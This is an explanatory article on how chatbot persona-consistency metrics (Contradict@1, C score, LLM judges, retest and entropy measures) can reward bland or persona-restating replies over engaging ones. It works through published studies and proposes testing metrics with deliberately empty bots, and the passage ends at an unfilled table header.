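# Consistency and engagingness in chatbot evaluation: why bland replies can score well and how to detect it

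## Consistency, engagingness and the problem of bland replies

Researchers judge chatbots partly on consistency and engagingness. *Consistency* is how well a chatbot's statements agree with its assigned *persona* (a short description of the character it has to play), its earlier statements, or its previous answers to the same question. *Engagingness* is how much people enjoy talking with the chatbot or want to continue the conversation. Improving one can reduce the other, so a consistency score alone can hide a loss of engagingness.

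Suppose a chatbot has the persona of a vegetarian who likes swimming, and a user asks what it is having for dinner. It could reply, "Ribs! My neighbour has been smoking them since six this morning and the whole street smells of it." It could also reply, "I don't know," or "Lentil curry, if I get out of the pool before the shop shuts."

For a single reply, a metric that counts contradictions penalizes the one about ribs and gives full marks to both the good answer and "I don't know". Over a long conversation, "I don't know" may well score higher, because every specific reply adds claims that a later reply can contradict, such as the pool, the shop and the plan for the evening.

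The claims about the ribs and the curry are *checkable statements*, meaning they could agree or conflict with the persona, an earlier reply or a fact. A *bland reply* is generic or repetitive, whether or not it asserts anything, and an *empty reply* is a bland reply with no checkable statement in it. A chatbot that answers every question with "I'm a vegetarian and I love to swim" is bland even though it makes checkable statements. It is *restating its persona* and, like a chatbot that gives only empty replies, will never contradict itself. Both kinds of reply lack *specificity*, which is how closely a reply is tied to its own context as opposed to the many others it would fit.

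### What counts as consistent

The vegetarian eating ribs conflicts with a persona. Two other failures need no persona at all, and Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, a framework for interrogating chatbots that play people, give an example of each. A simulated patient who denies any drug allergy and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin contradicts an earlier reply. A simulated user who gives two different ages when asked the same question twice fails on being asked again. (*PICon* also checks claims against real-world facts. That is closer to accuracy, and the definition above leaves it out.)

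Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, use a variant of the repeated question. A language model infers from the conversation so far how the character would answer a set of diagnostic questions, without asking the chatbot, and compares those answers with the persona. This can detect when a chatbot playing a socially anxious patient gradually becomes keen on large parties, even if no single line is an obvious contradiction.

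Researchers disagree about how broadly to define inconsistency. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, count two statements as contradictory if the same person would be unlikely to make both, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. *PICon* leaves out preferences, personality and speaking style, on the grounds that real people combine seemingly conflicting traits all the time. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their metrics may penalise justified changes of mind. So "consistency" can mean rather different things in different papers.

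### PersonaChat and its ratings

Much of the research on persona consistency builds on PersonaChat, a dataset that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. The vegetarian swimmer comes from the example they saw. The researchers then paired other workers at random, gave each a persona, and asked them to chat and get to know each other, which produced 10,907 conversations with 162,064 messages. In an early trial the workers talked too much about their own personas, so the researchers told them to ask questions as well as answer them, and had the software reject messages that copied the persona's wording.

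Zhang and colleagues evaluated each chatbot by substituting it for one worker in a pair without telling the other. The human partner then scored it from 1 to 5 on fluency, on engagingness "disregarding fluency", and on consistency. The instructions gave "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as an example of inconsistency. The partner also had to choose which of two personas was the chatbot's. Some of the models retrieved ready-made replies from the training data, and others composed them word by word.

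| Speaker | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Persona picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 95% |
| Retrieval model, no persona | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Retrieval model, with persona | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 81% |
| Composing model, no persona | 3.17 | 3.18 | 2.98 | 51% |
| Composing model, with persona | 3.08 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 72% |
| Model trained on Twitter, no persona | 3.21 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 57% |

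Giving a model a persona made it more recognisable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it also made the models more consistent, although not more engaging, and they describe balancing fluency, engagement, consistency and a persistent persona as a challenge for future research. Their results are slightly less favourable than that conclusion. Each model had 100 conversations, and the ratings varied widely. Assuming the conversations are independent, the retrieval model's gain of 0.08 in consistency is less than half its standard error, while its loss of 0.38 in engagingness is about two and a half times its standard error.

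A side experiment offers a possible reason. The researchers tried to guess the human partner's persona from the chatbot's messages alone, and did better when the chatbot had no persona of its own. They suggest that such a chatbot may talk less about itself and respond more to its partner.

The table also shows why engagingness needs its own scale. The Twitter model was as fluent as the composing model without a persona (3.21 against 3.17) but far less engaging (1.75 against 3.18). Humanness, meaning how far the chatbot passes for a person, is a third quality. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with 28 versions of a PersonaChat model. The best came close to human scores for engagingness but fell far below them for humanness. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) also treats engagingness and humanness as separate questions.

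Engagingness also differs from usefulness. A trainee therapist may need to practise on a withdrawn, monosyllabic patient, even though nobody would call the conversation enjoyable. A low engagingness score is not a fault here, so the evaluator needs another way to distinguish a well-played reticent character from a chatbot that can only give bland replies.

### Raters, inference labels and LLM judges

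Scores for these qualities come from people, classifiers, or other language models. PersonaChat uses a 1-to-5 Likert scale, on which a rater scores one chatbot at a time, in absolute terms. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) lists the weaknesses of this method: raters use the numbers differently, the pool of raters changes over time, and the first chatbot a rater sees affects the scores of the next. In a pairwise comparison, the rater instead sees two chatbots and picks one. Either method can work on single replies or whole conversations. Whether raters see the whole conversation matters a lot for bland replies, because a rater who sees only one reply cannot know that the chatbot has already given it four times.

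Classifiers for consistency mostly rely on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another (*entailment*), conflicts with it (*contradiction*) or does neither (*neutrality*). In the dataset of Welleck and colleagues, a remark about listening to music to focus for "my chess tournaments" entails "i like to play chess", while a statement that the speaker doesn't enjoy preparing food contradicts one that they like to cook. "How are you today?" is neutral towards "i drink espresso", and greetings and comments on the weather are neutral towards any persona sentence.

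Empty replies, like greetings, are neutral. *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019) describes a training set of 1.1 million pairs in which generic responses such as "I don't know" are labelled neutral by construction. The label is correct, but it describes how two sentences relate and doesn't measure the quality of the reply.

Classifiers of this kind are accurate on text that resembles their training data. The best one that Welleck and colleagues trained on dialogue labelled 92% of human-checked test pairs correctly, while a similar classifier trained on image captions labelled 47% correctly. These classifiers also compare only two sentences at a time, so they miss contradictions that depend on three.

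An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores another model's replies. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) includes a typical prompt, in which the judge receives a personality profile, the conversation and a candidate reply, and returns a score from 1 (clearly inconsistent) to 5 (clearly consistent). The middle grade is for replies that are "mixed, borderline, or genuinely uncertain", and the scale has no separate grade for replies that contain nothing to judge.

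Abdulhai and colleagues compared an LLM judge's yes-or-no verdicts with human ratings and found agreement between 50% and 94%, depending on the task and the kind of consistency. The 94% was for contradictions between lines of small talk. The judge found very few of these, and when nearly every line is consistent, two raters will often agree by chance. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, the score was a moderate 0.47. In *Persona-Pruner* (2026), a study of small role-playing models, LLM judges' rankings correlated at 0.87 with those of 50 participants, but the rankings combined character fidelity with storyline quality and anthropomorphism.

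### Why early chatbots drifted to "I don't know"

The first neural chatbots gave bland replies even though no consistency metric rewarded them. They learned from millions of pairs of messages and replies, and answered a message S with the reply T that had the highest probability p(T|S). In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) give the example of a model trained on 20 million pairs of film subtitles. For the question "How old are you?", it ranked "I don't know" first, with an average log-probability of −0.79, followed by "I'm fine" at −1.06. "Twenty-five" came much lower, at −1.64.

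A bland reply can be the most likely one partly because of how probability is divided among answers. People give different answers when asked their age, so each specific age gets a small share of the probability, while "I don't know" gets some for nearly every question. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) called the most likely reply "in effect a consensus response" of the people in the training data.

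The remedy proposed in 2015 was to choose the reply T to a message S that maximises log p(T|S) − λ log p(T). The second term penalises replies that are probable regardless of the message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Up to a weighting, this is the same as scoring a reply by how easily one could guess the message from it. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points out that "I don't know" can follow almost anything, so it reveals very little about the message. On Twitter data, the version based on guessing the message raised the share of distinct word pairs in the output from 0.107 to 0.270.

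The 2016 paper also shows that replies could be inconsistent when they were not vague. One model, trained on 25 million Twitter snippets, placed its home in Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, and gave its age as 16 and then 18. It had learned from thousands of people and had no single persona. Blandness and inconsistency have a common source here, and making such a model vaguer would also have made it contradict itself less.

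Current chatbots can easily state an age, but some pressure towards bland replies remains. Abdulhai and colleagues note that training on human preferences often reduces linguistic diversity and pushes models towards cheerful personas. Of the three models they tested, Llama-8B had the lowest persona consistency in open-ended conversation, at 0.62 compared with 0.96 for Mistral-7B. Their impression was that Llama-8B's output was more complex, and they suspected a trade-off between richness and stability, but they report no measurement of richness.

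### Who measures persona consistency now

Much of the recent interest comes from people who want chatbots to stand in for humans. Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026), in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, test a simulated client for future online counsellors to practise on. In one scenario it plays a mother who thinks her son smokes marijuana. Some of their questions ask for details that the persona description omits, where an evasive reply is safest. They also mention an earlier simulator of callers to a suicide-prevention line, whose replies were shorter than those of real callers, which harmed the training. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which simulated patients with depression are "cured" within a few turns.

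Simulated students have similar problems. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites interviews with teachers who had tutored some and found their language too uniformly complex for the learners they represented. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of student personas with ADHD, hypothesizes that simulations are least reliable for partial, borderline profiles, which are the most common in real populations.

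Social scientists use personas to produce synthetic survey respondents. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) compared model answers with US survey data across more than 70,000 cases and found no clear overall gain from adding a persona. Keeping to a character therefore does not guarantee answers like those of the people that character represents. *PICon* compared eight groups of persona chatbots, including the role-play product Character.ai, with 63 human participants, and none of the groups matched the humans' overall consistency.

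*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which uses simulated users to test agents that operate a web browser, reports a result similar to the dinner example. Only 11.1% of its test runs contained a contradiction of the user's persona, but on average the simulated users clearly expressed just 15.4% of the traits in their profiles. Some omissions are natural, since few people describe their device while running an errand, but a trait that never comes up cannot be contradicted. As Kim and colleagues write in *PICon*, evasive answers leave consistency "unmeasurable rather than high".

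A chatbot can improve its consistency score by asserting less or by repeating itself, and you cannot tell from the score alone whether it has done so. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) had already noted in *Will I Sound Like Me?* that any system can achieve perfect consistency by producing "boring utterances with very little variance". They reported that their own method kept engagingness steady.

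## What each consistency metric gives to a bland reply

Two imaginary chatbots are enough to compare the main consistency metrics. Both play the vegetarian swimmer from PersonaChat, whose persona has three more sentences, about a father who used to work for Ford, a favourite band and a new job in advertising. The *empty bot* answers everything with "I don't know". The *restating bot* answers everything with "I'm a vegetarian and I love to swim." (Where a metric scores mood or personality, assume that it recites the relevant trait instead, as in "I'm a happy person".)

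| Metric | What it measures | Empty bot | Restating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict@1 (lower is better) | How often the top-ranked reply contradicts the persona | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt-to-line consistency | Share of lines that a judge finds consistent with the persona | 1 or 0, depending on the judge | 1 |
| Line-to-line consistency | Share of lines that conflict with no earlier line | 1 | 1 |
| Entail@1 | How often the top-ranked reply agrees with a persona fact | 0% | 100% |
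| C score | Persona sentences entailed minus persona sentences contradicted | 0 | +2 |
| Retest consistency | Stability of a trait score over repeated runs | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy, with neutral replies counted against the chatbot (lower is better) | Spread of trait labels over many replies | 1 | 0 |
| Persona detection | How often a rater picks the right persona out of two | 50% | Near 100% |
| Right-minus-wrong gap | Score against the right persona minus score against a wrong one | 0 on average | Large |

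The restating bot scores well in every row. The empty bot's scores range from perfect to the worst possible, depending mostly on how the metric counts a reply that neither agrees nor conflicts with anything.

### Counting contradictions

Welleck and colleagues test dialogue models by having them rank 31 possible next replies to a conversation. One is the real reply, ten agree with a fact in the persona, ten contradict it, and ten are random replies from elsewhere. *Contradict@1* is the percentage of conversations in which the model ranks a contradicting reply first, and *Entail@1* is the percentage in which it ranks an agreeing one first. Random ranking would give a Contradict@1 of 10/31, or 32%.

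Neither bot can rank candidates, so these scores are for hypothetical ranking models that behave the same way. The ranking version of the empty bot always puts the emptiest candidate first. That will be one of the ten random replies, because the other 21 all state a fact about the speaker. It therefore scores about 0% on Contradict@1, the best possible score, and about 0% on Entail@1. The ranking version of the restating bot picks the candidate closest to the persona, so it scores 0% on Contradict@1 and 100% on Entail@1.

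To reduce contradictions, Welleck and colleagues lowered a candidate's score whenever their classifier found that it contradicted the persona. Irrelevant replies, like agreeing ones, were not penalized. On a test set about pets, family and possessions, Contradict@1 fell from 32.5% to 9.0% and Entail@1 rose from 55.2% to 74.6%. The share of top-ranked replies that did neither, found by subtracting both figures from 100%, rose from 12.3% to 16.4%. (This assumes that Entail@1 includes the real reply, since otherwise the percentages would add up to more than 100.) Most of the fall in contradictions on this set was therefore matched by a rise in agreeing replies. On a set about personal attributes, contradictions fell by 2.3 points, and a rise in replies unrelated to the persona offset about half of that fall.

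In their 2020 work on the same test, Kim and colleagues report this remainder separately as *Neutral@1*. It takes no extra work to compute and would make the empty bot's counterpart easy to spot, because that bot would score about 100%.

Human ratings can also distinguish lines that agree with a persona from lines that merely don't contradict it. After each conversation, Welleck and colleagues had the human partner mark which of the chatbot's lines were consistent with its persona and, separately, which contradicted it. Without the penalty, 24% of lines were marked consistent and 23% contradictory. With it, 28% were marked consistent and 19% contradictory. If no line was marked as both, 53% were neither in each case, so the drop in contradictions here did not come from an increase in neutral lines.

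Abdulhai and colleagues score free conversation with an LLM judge instead of a fixed list of candidates. Their *prompt-to-line consistency* is

(1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ), summed over t = 1 to T,

where P is the persona, rₜ is the chatbot's line number t out of T, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. The restating bot gets 1.00. The empty bot's score depends on how the judge reads its instructions, which are to mark a line as inconsistent if it contradicts the speaker's background or if "the intention does not align with" that background. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, but it doesn't obviously align with being a vegetarian either. The judge also sees each line on its own, without the conversation. It therefore gets exactly the same input on every turn, and a judge that always answers the same input in the same way will give the empty bot either 1.00 or 0.00, with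 nothing in between.

The same wording can count against a chatbot for adding details. In one published example, the chatbot plays Ethan, who according to his persona comes from Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery. The chatbot says he grew up in the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue, which contradicts the persona. It then describes climbing down a cliff to reach an injured hiker, and the judge rejects this line partly because Ethan "has no stated background in search and rescue or climbing". By that reasoning, the vegetarian swimmer's lentil curry would also be inconsistent, since the persona doesn't mention it. A judge this strict penalises invented details as well as contradictions, which favours the restating bot because it never invents any.

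*Line-to-line consistency* compares the chatbot with itself:

(1/(T − 1)) Σ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), summed over t = 2 to T, with i running over all the lines before t.

Because the metric takes the minimum, line t fails if it conflicts with any earlier line. The judge receives the conversation so far, but not the persona, and lists the earlier lines that clearly conflict with line t, or returns an empty list if there are none. Both bots get 1.00, and a judge is unlikely to score them differently.

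### How the score falls as a chatbot says more

Line-to-line consistency also favours quiet chatbots over talkative ones when neither is bland and both are equally careful. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a chatbot makes k checkable statements per turn for T turns, and that any two of its statements conflict with probability q. Line t contains k statements and the earlier lines contain k(t − 1), which gives k²(t − 1) pairs to compare. If each pair conflicts or not independently of every other pair, line t has no conflicts with probability

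(1 − q)^(k²(t − 1)).

The expected score is the average of this over lines 2 to T. Writing a for (1 − q)^(k²), the average is a geometric series with the sum

a(1 − a^(T − 1)) / ((T − 1)(1 − a)).

With q = 0.002, meaning that one pair of statements in 500 conflicts, the results are as follows.

| Checkable statements per turn | Score over 20 turns | Score over 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
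| 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The chatbots that make one, two and three statements per turn are equally careful, since they have the same q. In a 20-turn conversation, the chatbot that makes three statements per turn has about three failing lines, while the one that makes a single statement per turn has one failing line every two or three conversations. As long as the score is high, the share of failing lines is roughly qk²T/2. Doubling the length of a conversation doubles this share, and doubling the number of statements per turn quadruples it.

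The independence assumption is not realistic. A claim such as "I've never owned a pet" can conflict with several later remarks, so real conflicts tend to bunch on fewer lines, and the true loss would be smaller than the table shows. q will also differ between chatbots, because twenty statements about dinner have more chances to conflict than twenty on unrelated subjects. But extra statements can only add conflicts, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the assumption. A comparison of two chatbots on this metric should also count their checkable statements, because the same q would produce a score of 0.98 with one statement per turn and 0.84 with three.

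Prompt-to-line consistency is less sensitive because the persona stays the same length while the conversation grows. With five persona sentences and the same q, a line with one checkable statement has a 0.99 probability of passing and a line with three has a 0.97 probability, however long the conversation is.

On this arithmetic alone, prompt-to-line scores should be higher than line-to-line scores in long conversations, but Abdulhai and colleagues often found the reverse. In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B scored 0.99 line-to-line and only 0.62 prompt-to-line. The model may have kept to its own inventions better than to its persona, as Ethan does. The judge's instructions probably contributed too, since one prompt requires a clear conflict to mark a line inconsistent, while the other requires only a lack of alignment. The researchers also reminded the models to keep each turn under two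 sentences, which limits k and makes the models easier to compare.

### Counting agreement

A metric that gives credit only for agreement deals with the empty bot easily, but favours the restating bot. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, introduced the most widely used one, the *C score*. A classifier compares a reply u with each of the m sentences in the persona and returns +1 for entailment, 0 for neutrality and −1 for contradiction. The score is the sum:

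C(u) = NLI(u, p₁) + NLI(u, p₂) + … + NLI(u, pₘ).

The empty bot gets 0, because empty replies are neutral. The restating bot gets +2, because its one line entails both "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". A bot that recited all five persona sentences on every turn would get +5. These scores are what a perfect classifier would give, but the classifier's measured accuracy was 88%.

Actual systems score much lower than the restating bot. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, replies written by people averaged 0.33, a sixth of the restating bot's score. Their own model, which learned each character from a few sample conversations, averaged 0.20, and a model that was given the persona text averaged 0.07. A model that was given only the conversation averaged −0.03, slightly below the score for "I don't know". People playing a persona talk mostly about other things, so a C score well above the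 human level is a reason to read the conversations before treating it as a good result.

Lee, Lee and Gan (2021), in *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning*, show this happening in trained models. They trained the models to produce the next reply and to write out the speaker's whole persona from the conversation so far. A weight α set the balance between the two tasks, and a lower α put more emphasis on writing out the persona. Three raters scored 50 replies from each model on a scale from −1 to 1. The following results are for models that had seen five sample conversations per character.

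| Weight α on replying | C score | Rated consistency | Rated fluency | Rated coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.03 | −0.12 |

The C score rises all the way down the table, but the raters' consistency scores stop rising at α = 0.7, and by α = 0.5 the replies are barely fluent and make little sense in context. With only 50 replies per model, the small differences in rated consistency could be noise, but the loss of fluency is too large to be. Fluency fell in the same way with ten sample conversations per character, although coherence was more erratic there. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model with too much weight on the persona learns to include as much of it as possible regardless of context, and they recommend α = 0.8.

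In one example, the model's character goes to church every Sunday and drives a Ford pickup. When the other speaker mentions that her mother is a doctor, the model replies, "sure, i pick him up for church every sunday with my ford pickup". It is unclear who "him" is, but the reply would probably earn +2 because it mentions two persona facts.

The C score also subtracts contradictions from agreements, so a reply that entails one persona sentence and contradicts another gets 0, the same as "I don't know". Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, therefore report the proportion of contradictions as well. They had four language models generate conversations between pairs of characters, and compared characters whose persona sentences were all negative in tone with characters whose sentences were all positive. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the negative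 characters had a higher C score (0.52 against 0.45) but also more contradictions (13.5% against 8.8%). They talked about their personas more, so they both agreed and conflicted with them more often. An LLM judge that scored consistency from 1 to 5 rated the positive characters higher, at 4.67 against 4.55. The C score and the judge's ratings differed in this way for three of the four models.

Before scoring, Jun and Lee discarded conversations in which a model refused to answer or repeated itself, which left 58,000 of about 60,000. This filter would have removed both bots. It is reasonable for studying normal conversation. In a comparison of two systems, however, it would remove the worst conversations of a system that often repeats itself and keep its best, so the results need to include the number discarded for each system, as Jun and Lee's do.

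### Asking again

When an evaluator asks the same question twice, as in *PICon*, any constant answer is perfect, so both bots get 100%.

A version for personality traits has the same property. A judge gives each run of the same prompt a trait score, for example from 1 (very introverted) to 5 (very extroverted), and *retest consistency* is

1 − 2 × SD / (max − min),

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores over the runs, and max and min are the ends of the scale. A chatbot that gives the same reply every time has a standard deviation of 0 and a score of 1, whatever the reply is and whatever the persona was. A shy chatbot with the persona of an extrovert would score 1 as well.

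The *Q&A consistency* of Abdulhai and colleagues, which also checks the answers against the persona, uses K multiple-choice questions with reference answers a₁ to a_K. The score is the share of matches:

(1/(TK)) Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ), summed over all turns and questions,

where âₜₖ is the answer to question k after turn t. In their experiments K was 5 and each question had five options. According to the formula, the answers come from the conversation so far. The published prompt, however, also gives the model the persona. A model could say "I don't know" throughout the conversation, then read the right answers off the persona and score close to 1.

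The result changes if the evaluator withholds the persona and has a separate model answer from the conversation alone. If there is one question for each of the swimmer's five persona sentences, the empty bot's expected score is 0.20, because its conversation gives no information and the separate model has to guess. The restating bot's conversation settles two of the questions, which gives (2 + 3 × 0.2)/5 = 0.52. A bot that recited the whole persona would get 1.00. Withholding the persona makes the metric measure how much the chatbot has revealed, so a bot can raise its score efficiently by repeating its persona.

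Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, chose a different remedy and counted neutrality as a failure. They gave models personas such as a happy person or an economically left-wing one, had them write essays and social media posts, answer surveys and chat, and used an LLM judge to label each open-ended reply. If the judge had little confidence in its label, the reply counted as neutral. Their consistency measure is the entropy of the labels,

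−Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n,

where P(x) is the proportion of replies with label x and n is the number of possible labels. It is 0 when every reply has the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly spread. Reusens and colleagues treat a neutral reply as a random choice among the labels, on the grounds that a persona has to show itself in order to be consistent.

Counting half of the neutral replies as happy and half as sad moves the empty bot from the best score to the worst. All its replies are neutral, so its entropy is 1. The restating bot says "I'm a happy person" every time and gets a perfect score of 0.

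Splitting neutral replies evenly makes characters look less consistent when they talk about other things. Suppose a chatbot is recognisably happy in half its replies and neutral in the rest, which might be about train times. The neutral half is split evenly, so the proportions are 75% happy and 25% sad, and the entropy is 0.81. A chatbot that is openly sad in a quarter of its replies and happy in the others also scores 0.81, although only this second chatbot has contradicted its persona. Reusens and colleagues found high entropy for political personas and attribute much of it to replies that expressed no political view. Expressing no political view seems appropriate rather than inconsistent when a chatbot is answering everyday questions.

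### Telling the right persona from a wrong one

Another metric tests whether people can tell which persona the chatbot has, as when Zhang and colleagues asked the human partners to choose between two personas. "I don't know" doesn't help them choose, so the empty bot should score 50%. The restating bot should score close to 100%, unless the other persona is also a vegetarian who swims. PersonaChat includes a reworded version of every persona, in which "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". Showing raters that version would make word-for-word copying less useful, but a bot that talks only about swimming would be just as easy to recognise.

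In practice, 50% is not a dependable floor. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on film subtitles had no persona, and their partners picked the persona counted as correct only 35% to 42% of the time. With 100 conversations per model, the standard error is about 5 points, so the lowest figure is three standard errors below chance. The paper doesn't explain this result. An evaluator who needs a floor is better off measuring it with a deliberately empty chatbot than assuming 50%.

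An LLM judge can make a finer comparison by scoring the same reply against a right persona and a wrong one. Dollis, Brito and colleagues did this in *When Avatars Have Personality* (2025) for virtual patients that doctors can use to practise consultations in virtual reality. They simulated 500 six-turn consultations with a scripted doctor, using five illnesses and five personalities. A judge scored all 3,000 patient replies from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the assigned personality, and again for a wrong one chosen at random. The study reports both scores for four of the five personalities.

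| Assigned personality | Score against the right personality | Score against a wrong one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extroverted and anxious | 4.65 | 2.21 | 2.44 |
| Extroverted and confident | 4.39 | 2.49 | 1.90 |
| Introverted and irritable | 3.04 | 3.08 | −0.04 |
| Introverted and distrustful | 1.92 | 3.18 | −1.26 |

The empty bot would have an average gap of zero on a test like this, provided that every personality appears equally often and the judge is stable. Its reply never changes, so its average scores against the right personality and against a random wrong one both equal the judge's average score for "I don't know" across all the personalities. The gap can still differ from zero for a single personality, since "I don't know" suits an introvert better than an extrovert. A generous judge raises both scores equally, so the gap stays the same. This is an advantage over prompt-to-line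 consistency, where a judge's generosity alone can raise the empty bot's score from 0 to 1.

Reserved characters can be hard to tell from empty ones. Dollis and colleagues suspect that short replies don't contain enough material to convey irritation or distrust. This explanation fits the irritable patient, whose gap is almost exactly what an empty bot would have. It fits the distrustful patient less well, because a lack of evidence should not make a reply match the wrong personalities much better than the right one. The model may have failed to play distrust. The test design may also have contributed, because the distrustful patient was supposed to give only minimal information unless pressed, and the doctor's lines were fixed, so the doctor could not press for more.

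Some evidence suggests that a terse character is recognisable over a whole consultation. Four practising doctors each talked to an introverted, calm patient and an extroverted, anxious one. They rated the introverted patient 4.5 out of 5 for introversion and 5.0 for calmness, and gave both patients 4.25 for consistency. But two of the doctors said that the introverted patient broke the illusion of realism "in many moments". The sample was very small, and this was not one of the personalities that failed the automatic test. Still, scoring a reserved character reply by reply probably underrates it, and a judge that reads the whole conversation before choosing between personas would be fairer.

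The method in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* has a separate label for bland replies. The judge model assigns probabilities to three labels for each of three aspects of a reply: its aim, its manner toward the other person, and its style. For a very agreeable character, the labels for manner are warm and accommodating, "flat, generic, or insufficiently diagnostic", and blunt. The final score is the probability of the label that fits the persona, averaged over the three aspects.

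For "I don't know", most of the probability should go to the middle label, so the empty bot gets a low score. The restating bot, which usually scores well, may also do badly here because the method measures how the character behaves, and "I'm a vegetarian and I love to swim" shows no particular warmth towards anyone. But the final score uses only one of the three probabilities, so a generic reply and one that is openly out of character can both score near 0. An evaluator should keep the other two probabilities, which would distinguish these replies.

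To check the method, its developers took replies that fitted a persona and swapped in the opposite persona, which a good judge should score lower. With Qwen2.5 as the judge, the new method scored the right pairing above the wrong one in 97.6% of cases, compared with 77.8% for an ordinary 1-to-5 rating. In a harder test with wrong answers that were close to right, the figures were 68.2% and 36.5%. Those tests show that the method can distinguish one personality from another, but they include no deliberately bland replies, so the empty bot's low score is still an untested prediction from the method's design.

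### Scoring single sentences and comparing words with behaviour

A long reply can swing between extremes and still average out to the right personality, so Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, have a judge score each sentence separately, again from 1 to 5 on a trait such as extroversion. They compute three measures from these scores. Accuracy is the share of sentences whose scores fall in the persona's range. Internal consistency is 1 − 2 × SD / (max − min), where SD is the standard deviation of the sentence scores within one reply. Their version of retest consistency measures how far the sentence scores from one run would have to move to match the distribution from another, rescaled so that identical runs get 1.

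The restating bot says "I'm an extroverted person" and gets 1 on all three measures. The empty bot's scores depend on a filter. Shin and colleagues drop sentences to which the judge cannot assign a trait score, such as a remark that the past few weeks have been a whirlwind. If the judge cannot score "I don't know" either, no sentences are left and all three measures are undefined. That is a reasonable result for the empty bot, but few chatbots are completely empty. If nine in ten of a chatbot's sentences show no trait, its scores cover only the remaining tenth, and readers cannot know this unless the evaluator also reports how many sentences the filter removed.

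A judge might instead give "I don't know" a 3, the middle of the scale. Internal and retest consistency would then both be 1. Accuracy would be 1 for a persona that is "neither extroverted nor introverted" and 0 for an extrovert or an introvert. Five of the study's 15 personas are of the neutral kind, so the empty bot's accuracy would average 0.33 across all 15. Shin and colleagues' example of good role-play for such a persona is an essay about an ordinary day of coffee, work and a short walk that was "nothing special, nothing bad". The essay is dull but entirely in character. For these personas, no consistency metric can distinguish a chatbot that plays an average person from one that gives empty replies.

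*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares what a chatbot reports about itself with what it does. The chatbot fills in a questionnaire on six traits, including assertiveness and intellectual curiosity. It then chooses what to do in 30 situations and answers 18 open questions, which an LLM judge scores for the same traits. The consistency score is the Pearson correlation r between the six self-reported scores and the six scores from behaviour. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the traits the chatbot rates highest in itself are also the ones it shows most.

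Neither bot can take this test unmodified, because "I don't know" is not an answer to a multiple-choice question. If the evaluator replaced every missing answer with the middle of the scale, all six scores would be equal. Computing the correlation would then mean dividing by a standard deviation of zero, so the empty bot would have no consistency score.

A nearly bland chatbot is a bigger problem, because correlation ignores the size of the differences. Suppose a chatbot rates itself 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3 on the six traits, and its behaviour scores 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.0. It claims a vivid personality and shows almost none, yet the two sets of scores lie on a straight line, so r is 1. Lin's concordance coefficient also penalises differences in average and spread, and gives the same chatbot 0.20. For the open questions, the researchers report average correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 on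 their three datasets and average concordances of 0.42 to 0.59. Concordance was lower partly because the behaviour scores covered a narrower range than the self-reports.

Restating can also help here. When the prompt gave the model a well-known character's trait levels, the correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.74 when it had only raw dialogue. A model can copy stated trait levels into the questionnaire and then pick the matching option in each situation, so the researchers treat 0.92 as an upper reference point. They also check whether each persona's behaviour matches its own self-report better than it matches other personas' self-reports. A chatbot that behaved in the same generic way under every persona would fail that check, even if its behaviour agreed closely with one of its questionnaires.

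## Testing a metric with deliberately empty chatbots

The scores above for the empty bot and the restating bot follow from the metrics' definitions. A real evaluation also involves a judge, a prompt and often a filter, whose effects are hard to predict. But bots this simple take only minutes to write, so an evaluator can measure their scores in the full evaluation before trusting the metric.

### The procedure

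These five bots cover most of the weaknesses described so far.

| Bot | What it replies | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
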